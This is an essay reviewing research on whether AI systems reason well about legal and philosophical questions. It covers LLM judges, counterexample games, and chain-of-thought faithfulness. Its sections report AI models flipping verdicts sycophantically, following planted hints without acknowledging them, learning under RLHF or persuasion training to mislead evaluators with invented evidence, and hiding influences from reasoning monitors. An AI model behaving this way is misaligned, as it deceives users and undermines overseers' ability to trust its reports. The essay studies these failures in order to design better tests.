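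GPT-5-nano seems the most independent of the four judges in the first column only because it was close to guessing. Its verdict changed in more than half the trials when the sides swapped places, although the order of the arguments has nothing to do with who should win. A one-sided argument nearly always changed its verdict too. The large models from the main American laboratories did much better, but the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still changed its verdict in 11% of trials when the order changed.

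A one-sided argument changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict 11% of the time when that verdict was out of view, and 55% of the time when it was part of the conversation. The other Claude models showed the same pattern. This is strange, because people tend to defend a position harder once they have committed to it. Suttle and Lillis attribute the models' behavior to sycophancy, which training for helpfulness can produce. When the verdict was part of the conversation, the opposing argument came from the user, so the model could please the user by agreeing. The problem largely disappears with two opposing advocates, because there is no single user to please.

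This gives a system answering the kidney question a practical reason to consider both sides before it answers. If the user raises an objection afterwards, the system may concede even when the argument does not warrant it. It would then look responsive, because it had addressed the objection and changed its mind, but it might have done the same for a bad objection.

#### Did the better arguments win?

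A judge should be moved by an advocate's better arguments but not by her better writing. To test which of these moves judges, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. If judges respond to content, the summary should help, and it should help weak advocates most. GPT-4o argued against itself before four judges, with the summary on one side only, and GPT-5.1 did the same. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but the advantage was small, though larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-5.1. Only one comparison was statistically significant by itself. In it, GPT-4o with the summary won 68% of the time before DeepSeek-chat.

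Persuadability also tended to be higher in American cases than in Irish ones, though the difference was significant for fewer than a third of the judge set-ups. Models have probably been trained on more American law, which should make them better at recognising good legal arguments in American cases, so this too suggests that content matters.

Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments and picked the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 best, as the models did, but neither rated GPT-4o worst, which the models consistently did. So the models responded to something in these arguments that the graduates did not notice or did not value, perhaps a legal point they missed or a feature of style.

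The number of arguments had some effect, but both versions of Gemini 3 Pro favoured the advocate who made fewer, while all four Qwen judges favoured the one who made more. An advocate who knew which model would decide could adjust how many arguments she made.

#### Does more reasoning make the verdict steadier?

The twenty judges form ten pairs, each with a version that reasons more and one that reasons less. If extra reasoning led models to settle hard cases on the merits, the order of the arguments should matter less to the versions that reason more. It mattered slightly more to them in seven pairs, equally in one, and less in two. The biggest difference was in GPT-5-nano, whose rate of changed verdicts fell from 58% to 31% with more reasoning. Extra reasoning seems to have helped this very weak judge and done little for the others.

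Among the large closed models, the versions that reasoned more were slightly less persuadable in five of six comparisons. Several smaller models showed the opposite pattern, and almost none of the differences was significant. No judge was tested without reasoning, because all of them were told to think step by step and even the versions with little reasoning wrote some out before deciding.

Suttle and Lillis did not grade the judges' opinions, so their results show whether arguments affected the verdicts but not whether the opinions answered the losing side. They noticed that the party a model named on its last line occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning above it.

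These results could help anyone setting up two advocates to argue about the kidney. The advocates should be equally good, and could be the same model. The system should also decide twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time. If the verdicts differ, it should report that the arguments did not settle the question. A human court can't decide the case afresh in this way because it cannot forget the first hearing.

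### Objection and repair

Unlike legal cases, philosophical questions often don't come with rules. The dataset in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) includes some questions without them, such as whether law is inherently connected to morality and whether judges should apply rules strictly or consider real-world consequences. Philosophers have defended both sides of each question, so the side a model takes shows its leanings. To judge its skill, we have to see how it handles an objection.

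Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied that skill directly in *The Counterexample Game*, named after a game that philosophy graduate students sometimes play to pass the time. One person defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. The stopped clock is one such counterexample.

The experiments started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One model wrote a counterexample, a second copy or a different model revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. The revising model was told not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. In the longer version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In the shorter version, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 worked through 10 rounds.

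In the longer version, accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds, then levelled off. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and its conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Despite the instruction, the later definitions read like lists of special cases. Nearly half of the first counterexamples were valid, meaning that the definition got the case wrong, but only 9% were valid by the last round. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the valid share fell from 69% at the start to between 17% and 30% in the second half of the game.

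Claude Opus 4.5 did all the grading, so Drucker and Mahowald checked it against five human raters: themselves and three graduate students in philosophy. Each rated the same 60 counterexamples. On average, the people accepted 32% and the model accepted 60%. In one case, a definition of "game" seemed to leave out children's make-believe with no fixed rules. The model accepted the objection on the grounds that developmental psychologists count make-believe as a game. Four of the five people rejected the objection because they did not think this kind of make-believe was a game.

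A human rater agreed with about 90% of the model's rejections of counterexamples but only about 47% of its acceptances. A model like this is useful for throwing out bad objections but unreliable for confirming good ones. If a second model reviews a system's answers, as a duty to give reasons might require, the system could put much of its effort into repairing faults that people would not recognise. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that spurious objections may be one reason the definitions grew without improving.

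People don't agree perfectly either. One definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters thought that she was not making an accusation in the relevant sense or that the definition otherwise failed, one thought the definition handled the case, and one thought the definition was ambiguous. People agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the model. But some counterexamples convinced everyone. For example, one definition described a game as something people do for fun, and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who takes no pleasure in a game.

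The experiment also tested something close to the use of precedent. In half of the chains the models saw every earlier counterexample and repair, and in the other half they saw only the current definition. Seeing this history made no difference. Counterexamples from Claude Opus 4.5 were valid 35% of the time with it and 36% without it, and in the longer game the definitions changed in much the same way in both conditions.

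But showing a system earlier cases demands less of it than requiring its answers to fit them. A court that gets a precedent wrong can expect the losing side to say so. In the game, nobody checked whether the fifth definition still handled the objection that had defeated the first. Some definitions lost conditions they had gained. In a typical chain of definitions of "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not merely know facts, came and went about four times. Nearly every definition of forgiving, however, required forgivers to give up resentment.

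A stricter game would keep a list of the counterexamples that human raters had accepted and reject any repair that failed one of them. The models would then have to fit earlier verdicts as well as answer new objections. They might still do this by adding more and more exceptions, just as a court can avoid a precedent by distinguishing each new case from it. A limit on length would make that harder and push the models towards a principle that covers several cases. Nobody has yet run this version.

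Drucker and Mahowald also did not ask people to play fifty quick rounds for comparison. Philosophers have improved their accounts of causation over decades, but people playing quick rounds might have ended up with long definitions and weak objections too. Some concepts may have no neat definition, as Wittgenstein argued about games. Claude Opus 4.5's successors may also do better.

Even so, the results count against a simple version of the duty, in which a system must answer every objection another system raises and its reasoning is judged by the number of answers. In this experiment, nearly all of the improvement came from the first two objections, and the rest mostly added words. An AI system would need the limit that courts use, which requires answers only to objections that would defeat the conclusion. It would also need a reviewer, probably human for now, who can recognise those objections.

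## Do an AI system's stated reasons show how it reached its answer?

Even a reviewer who can recognise a good objection sees only the reasons a model wrote down, which may not be what produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

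People use "reasoning" for three things in a language model. The computation is the arithmetic inside the model that produces each word. The reasoning trace is the text the model writes before its answer. The justification is the explanation it gives the reader with the answer. In the addition example, the justification misdescribed the computation.

A judicial opinion resembles the justification an AI system gives for its answer. A judge writes it for other people, often after she has decided, and chooses what to leave out. A model's reasoning trace is more like the notes she makes while working through the file, because the model uses what it has written there to produce its answer. Researchers who gave judges the war crimes appeal had no such notes. The nearest equivalent was the Chinese study's record of which documents each judge opened.

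### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by adding something to a question that should not affect the answer, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention the addition. This does not require looking inside the model. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

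Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint on newer models that write long reasoning traces. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated this test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to one of the three wrong options, picked at random. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, say, C. If the model had answered B before and now answered C, Young counted the hint as having changed the answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the trace and judged whether the trace openly relied on the hint.

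Five of the six hints were in words, and they account for 29,880 hinted answers. In 10,276 of these, about a third, the model switched to the hinted option. It acknowledged the hint in its trace in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. In the other 3,115, the trace contained an argument for the hinted option but no acknowledgement that the hint had played a part.

| Source of the hinted answer | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and three other models |
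|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two right-hand columns show two ways of scoring the same answers. The keyword search counted any trace that mentioned the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only those it judged to have relied on him. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young uses such differences to argue that faithfulness is not an objective property that a single number can capture. Percentages from different studies are certainly hard to compare. Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's figure, partly because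 his hints were more explicit.

The first row is relevant to a duty to fit earlier cases. Models rarely changed their answers to match one they had supposedly given before, but when they did, they acknowledged it less often than in any other row. A system that consults its past answers may therefore follow one without citing it, much as Chinese judges did with precedents.

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. About 87.5% of traces contained them, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Brevity may explain some of the gap, since a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be short. Still, a reader who saw only the final answer would have missed most of what the trace disclosed.

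### Newer models and users' opinions

In 2025 Anthropic wrote in its safety documents that hint tests no longer worked well because its newer models had largely stopped following the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports rerunning the tests on thirty models, all of which still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them more often than most and rarely mentioned them. But the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show only a summary of the trace, which may leave out a mention of the hint. An automated system ran the experiments, and the post's author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

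One of the post's examples is an ethical question about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, knowing that she will die without it. In its trace, DeepSeek-R1 noted that she was competent and that letting her refuse seemed straightforward. But a line of code in the question marked another option, asking a court to appoint a guardian, as correct, and the model chose it. Two models that graded the trace agreed that it mentioned the code but disagreed about whether it relied on the code.

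The thirty models also acknowledged hints less often when the hint pointed to the right answer. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers dropped questions that the models sometimes got right without help. This may be because a model can give a respectable argument for a right answer without mentioning the hint. If so, stated reasons are likely to be less faithful in philosophy, where many positions have respectable arguments.

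In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions of opinion, including one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received a cue to the user's views, such as whether she leaned towards utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their consequences, or deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong regardless of consequences. The cue was either a plain summary of her views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in her message or in the results of a tool the model had seemingly used.

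Gema and colleagues required the trace to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views; mentioning those views was not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers match the user's views and that the trace records such a decision for 40% of those. Then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30% of all its answers, match the user's views with no such decision recorded.

Every model recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the user's views or when the cue came from a tool rather than a message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages. Some of the unrecorded matches must be coincidence, since each scenario has only two sides. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only scenarios where the model took no firm position without a cue.

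A system with access to a user's mailbox could do the same with the kidney question. If her emails praise utilitarian charities, they might lead it to tell her that she must donate a kidney. It might argue from the drowning child example without mentioning the emails in either its reasoning trace or its justification.

### Is a trace that leaves something out unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that traces are bound to leave things out, because a model computes along many paths at once while a text gives one step after another. The paths can also duplicate one another. In one experiment, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace alone is not enough to explain an answer, and they recommend checking the trace by other means, such as altering a step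 to see whether the answer changes.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test wrongly counts traces as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. They took traces that had failed the hint test, on questions that required combining several facts, and applied other tests to them. Many of the traces were faithful by those tests, more than half in some models. This argument resembles Fallon's view that a judge can be candid without reporting everything that moved her. It is a good defence of a trace that leaves out a lookup table, but a weaker defence of one that leaves out a user's emails, because she would probably trust the answer less if she knew they had influenced it.

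A model that leaves a hint out of its trace has not necessarily written the trace to defend an answer it had already chosen. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a hint often influences the reasoning as the model writes it. The model leaves the hint out because a sentence acknowledging it would be of little use. However, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity that found they can settle on an answer early and keep writing out reasoning.

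Traces are more informative when the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* tested eleven models from six families with simple hints and with hints that required computation. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but followed the complex ones at close to that rate. A model that has to work out what a hint means may need to do so in its trace, where a monitor can read it. In the kidney case, a trace is therefore probably a better guide to how a model checked a principle against the violinist example than to why it gave that example so much weight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that overseers are less able to detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning than they were with GPT-5.6 Sol.

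Reasoning traces can also mislead when no artificial hint has been planted. On hard competition mathematics, models sometimes take an illogical step and still reach the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test in which models reviewed their own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in all 13 solutions where human checkers had confirmed one, so it may have been able to recognise the faults when it wrote the solutions. It also raised 40 false alarms, which weakens this evidence.

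### The hint test and the war crimes appeal

The hint test has the same basic design as the experiment in which the defendant's character influenced American judges who never mentioned it. But a model does not remember its first attempt, so researchers can ask it the same question with and without the hint and identify a particular answer that changed, which was impossible with the judges. A changed answer still doesn't prove that the hint caused the change, because models sometimes change their answers without one. When Redwood's researchers repeated, without a hint, questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got wrong, it answered correctly about 15% of the time.

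Another difference is that a professor's opinion is some evidence about a chemistry question, while the general's nationalism was no evidence on the legal question before the judges. A model that follows the professor's opinion without acknowledging it is therefore more like a judge who relies on a precedent she does not cite.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that going straight on would kill the women, it chose to swerve despite that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

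A judge's opinion is a justification, so it is more fairly compared with a model's final answer than with its trace. None of the 32 American judges mentioned the defendant's character, while 28.6% of the final answers in Young's study contained words connected with the hint, and nearly 70% of the traces acknowledged it. Judges also had a motive to leave out a prejudice, if they noticed it. Young's traces showed no sign of such a motive, since they acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than any other hint.

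### What an unfaithful justification is still good for

As with a judge's opinion, a reader can test a model's argument without knowing what led the model to make it. Barez and colleagues mention the view that a model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explain it from textbook medicine. A doctor can check that explanation against the patient's symptoms, but she may trust the model too much because the explanation sounds like a textbook.

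Predicting what the system will do next is harder. Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. Suppose a predictor is right 80 times out of 100 without the explanation and 86 times with it. The explanation has corrected 6 of its 20 mistakes, a gain of 30%. In general,

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

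Across 18 models and seven sets of questions on subjects such as health and business, the gain was between 11% and 37%. On moral dilemmas it averaged only 6%, or about one mistake corrected in every 17. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. In that test, the explanations of two untrained Qwen models did not help.

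A philosophical question is both moral and open-ended, so a reader should not expect the system to act on the principle it states. Someone who believed GPT-5.2's explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight ahead regardless of who was in the road. The researchers had to give it the second case to find out whether it would. A reviewer can test the kidney answer in the same way, by sending the question again from a user with different emails.

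## How could better reasoning be told apart from better rhetoric?

Sending the kidney question again with different emails can show whether a system acts on the reason it gives, but not whether the reason is good. Developers could ask readers to judge the reasons and train the system on their approval. The system may then learn to give reasons that convince readers, whether or not the reasons are good.

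Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly. Readers approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 60 answers in all. After training, they approve 72. The system may now answer 80 questions correctly, with readers approving right and wrong answers at the same rates as before (64 plus 8). Or it may still answer only 50 correctly but have become more convincing when it is wrong, so that readers approve 64% of its wrong answers (40 plus 32). A researcher could find out which happened by checking the answers if the questions were mathematical, but not if they were philosophical.

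Chat assistants get much of their training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes the assistant more likely to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophy and AI, worries that even if a model learns to do good philosophy from its initial training text, RLHF might replace that skill with skill at writing arguments that look good to users. He adds that people may not notice, because they often fail to recognise good philosophy.

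One reply is that the same could happen with economic policy, or anything else hard to evaluate. Dai answers that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but some philosophical mistakes might be permanent, for example if people used new technology to lock in the values they hold now.

### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect on tasks with right answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. After the model was trained with RLHF, they paid people to judge its work, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program.

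Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In one question-answering set-up, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they had not become careless.

Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the flaw in its argument. After RLHF, it argued consistently for wrong answers and supported them with convincing invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage. A duty to give reasons also requires consistency and cited support.

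Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious flaws in the question-answering task. The reward model was never given the passage, and the model in training was given so little of it that in 86 to 88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer. When they fixed these problems in one of the set-ups, using a newer model that could process the whole text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaming its reward. They did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

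Their result is reassuring about questions that a passage can settle. Without the passage, the reward model could only reward arguments for sounding right, and someone rating a philosophical argument never has a passage to consult. Unlike the reward model, though, she can check whether the argument is valid and whether it fits cases she already has a view on.

Later experiments rewarded persuasion openly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. One model acted as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another acted as a juror and reported, after each of three speeches, how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially how far the juror's estimate moved.

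When the juror started at 10%, training a small model raised the average shift from 49 percentage points to 86. It also raised the number of invented pieces of evidence from about one per trial to more than six. Logical argument moved the juror too, but the reward did not distinguish it from invention. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions when asked about them outside the trial, so not all of the inventions were lies. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining guidance on acceptable methods with reward penalties for other methods. Some clean examples also helped, but teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

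El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern in simulated elections. Training a model to win votes raised its vote share by 4.9% and its disinformation by 22.3%, and such misconduct appeared even when models were instructed to stay truthful.

Making more claims also persuades real people more, whether or not the claims are true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran almost 19,000 text conversations, in most of which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's view on a policy. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. But when the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only matched debaters who had received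 coaching.

Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. How much people felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false (correlation 0.05). Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a developer who trains on readers' immediate reactions would reward the full initial effect.

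### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that AI judges should be evaluated by how persuasive their opinions are. He proposed that experienced readers compare a system's opinions with those of human judges. If they found the system's opinions as persuasive as the human ones, he thought, people should in principle accept it as a judge.

Lawyers already assess human judges largely by reading their opinions. Nobody can look inside a judge's head either, so it seems unfair to demand more than written reasons from a machine.

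A system could pass Volokh's test while always ruling for the richer party in the kind of appeal Posner described, where an opinion for either side can look respectable. To detect this problem, researchers could have the system write an opinion for each side and show each half of the panel a different one. If both opinions persuade equally well, the panel's approval is no evidence that the system chose the right winner.

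Volokh's readers would be experts, so they would be harder to fool with some tricks. But Wen's evaluators were experienced too, and the two law graduates who compared arguments in Suttle and Lillis's study agreed barely more often than chance on which would persuade a judge. Volokh's test would also be less reliable for a system trained to pass it.

### Invented and misused sources

Citations are one part of an argument that a reader can check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The other side's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 court decisions about AI-invented material in filings.

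Courts have made the same mistake. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors and later told the Senate that their staff had used AI tools. One ruling attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them and misreported how some of those cases had ended.

A fabricated case is easy to catch because anyone can look it up, and a program can check every citation in a brief. Misuse of a real case takes longer to catch. Suppose a brief cites the rotten-stair decision for the rule that landlords must compensate any tenant who falls. The decision exists and the tenant did win, so a reader has to open it to learn that the landlord knew about the stair. She then has to decide whether his knowledge was part of the holding, which lawyers might dispute. The database therefore probably undercounts misused cases much more than invented ones.

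Philosophy has the same problem. An AI system could write that Thomson showed nobody is obliged to let another person use her body to stay alive. Thomson's article exists and contains the violinist example. But the claim leaves out what she wrote about the case where the violinist needs only one hour, and only someone who knows the article would notice.

If a developer penalises only invented sources, training may push a system towards misusing real ones. Wei and colleagues counted invented evidence and misrepresentation of the listed evidence separately. Both became more common with training, and both were among the methods most closely associated with persuading the juror. Checking a citation should therefore include comparing the claim with the cited passage and seeing whether the passage later qualifies it.

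### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Evaluators may do better if they rate each argument and leave the conclusion open. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, a collection of expert ratings. They call a question conceptual if people can make progress on it by considering arguments, even though it has no accessible true answer and no accepted method for settling it.

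Their example is utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that does the most good. Few people would claim to know whether it is true. But if someone proposes it without mentioning the trolley problem, where many people refuse to kill one person to save five, raising that problem is a sensible objection. The objection that utilitarianism breaks down when the amount of good is infinite is sensible too, but less central, and it hardly matters if the proposer has limited the theory to finite cases. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on all of this.

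The dataset contains 951 objections to 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the objections. Six people supplied the ratings, but one, Emery Cooper, rated nearly everything.

One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A sound objection is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. It would be faulty to object that the first premise contains the moral claim, because that premise only reports what she believes.

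| Dimension (0 to 1) | What it measures | Faulty objection, Cooper's rating | Faulty objection, Claude Opus 4's rating | Sound objection, Cooper's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the text depends on the claims attacked | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
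| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The faulty objection is brief and clear, and Claude Opus 4 accepted it without much thought.

Some of the rating rules work against rhetoric. An objection gets no credit for strength by citing what most philosophers believe, or by complaining that a text fails to justify its claims without saying which ones. An objection's centrality multiplied by its strength measures how far the objection should lower a reader's confidence in the text, and adding bad arguments does not raise that product. Hackenburg's participants, by contrast, were persuaded about as much by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones.

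To see how far raters agree, four people separately rated the same 52 objections, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They were to change a rating only for a reason about the argument itself, not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement with a weighted average of the gaps between ratings, where 0 means the ratings are identical. The raters' first ratings were between 0.08 and 0.13 from the final average, and their last ones were between 0.06 and 0.07 from it. GPT-5, the best model tested, was 0.17 away. The comparison slightly favors the human raters, because each person's own ratings are part of the average.

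Most of the early disagreements were about what a text or an objection meant. After discussion, the raters largely agreed on the strength of one objection even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct, which is good evidence for the thesis. In one of the three large disagreements that remained, a text argued that poverty does not make people unfree, because only interference by others does. The objection compared someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removed at birth. Raters scored its strength from 0.30 to 0.83, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. The stake in the pond, from the model answer on kidneys, would probably divide raters in the same way.

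Cooper and colleagues used a simpler score for ranking objections to the same text. If a person rates two objections 0.45 and 0.43 and a model ranks the second higher, the model loses 0.02. Averaged over 856 pairs, GPT-5 lost 0.080 and GPT-4o 0.146, against 0.173 for random guessing. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, slightly improving Claude Opus 4.1 (0.090 to 0.086) and making Claude Sonnet 4 worse (0.098 to 0.112). Cooper and colleagues guess that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to questions like these. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and its successors may do better.

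A model could score well on this dataset by recognising the researchers' prose rather than by judging the reasoning, because the objections written by models are mostly weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. To rule this out, someone could rewrite all the objections in one style and test the models again.

### Changing a decisive fact

Ratings measure how good an argument looks to careful people. A reviewer can test whether a system's conclusion depends on its argument by changing a fact and asking again.

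The model answer on kidneys gave permanent loss as its reason for allowing a refusal. The reviewer could invent an operation that lends the patient a kidney for a month and then returns it to the donor. If the system still allows a refusal but now cites the danger of surgery, then permanent loss was not its only reason, and perhaps not a reason at all. The test is stricter if she first asks the system which facts would change its answer.

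She then makes 20 changes that should affect the answer according to the system's stated reasons, and 20 that should not, such as changing the patient's name or planting a hint. Suppose the answer changes in 17 of the first group and 2 of the second. The difference, 85% minus 10%, is a fair score for how closely the answer follows the stated reasons. A system that never changes its answer scores zero, and so does one that changes it at random. If training raises readers' approval but not this score, the system has probably improved only its rhetoric. A high score does not show that the reasons are good, because someone who consistently applies a bigoted principle would also score high.

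### Matched cases

Another test is to ask the system a hundred questions about bodily help, each in a fresh session, and record the reason it gives each time. A program can then turn the reasons into rankings, as in Horty's model, and count the pairs of rankings that contradict each other. It would count one contradiction if the system told one user that permanent loss outweighs a life and told another the reverse.

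Vague reasons don't rank one consideration above another, so they never contradict each other. The test should also count how many of the other 99 questions each reason would settle. If contradictions become rarer and the reasons settle as many questions as before, the system is keeping better to its principles. But if the drop comes only from each reason settling fewer questions, its answers have become more evasive. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as with GPT-4o's contract rulings.

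### Hidden questions with known answers

A reviewer can also mix in questions that look philosophical but have answers she can check, such as whether an argument is valid, whether a set of requirements for a voting system is contradictory, or what Thomson wrote about the one-hour case. She keeps the answer key out of training and uses it only to score the answers.

If approval and accuracy on these checkable questions rise together, some of the improvement is real. If only approval rises, readers are being misled, and the share of wrong answers they accept measures how badly. If only accuracy rises, the system is reasoning better but readers have not noticed. However, a system may improve on the checkable questions and not on the others, as the results on extra reasoning suggest. It might also learn to recognise the checkable questions, so they have to resemble the rest.

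### Experts and lay readers

The same answers can go to both lay readers and philosophers. The lay readers report their opinion before and after reading, which measures persuasion. The philosophers rate the arguments on dimensions like Cooper's, without a time limit and without knowing which version of the system wrote them.

If only the lay readers rate a new version higher, its rhetoric has improved. If only the philosophers do, its reasoning has probably improved while its presentation has not. If both do, the result is ambiguous, because philosophers can also like a confident style. Putting every answer in the same plain format and capping its length would reduce this ambiguity. The cap matters for lay readers too, because they respond strongly to the number of claims. The philosophers should also disagree with one another about the conclusions. If they all shared one view, a system could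 win high ratings by adopting it.

### A rival paid to find the flaw

In a proposal known as debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who may know less than either, and each is rewarded for winning. Its proponents hope that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this with mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. When the judge worked alone, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues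 used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not to train the model.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not drop after peaking at 74.7%. The judge alone reached 72.6%, and a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 2.1 points of that 4.7-point gap.

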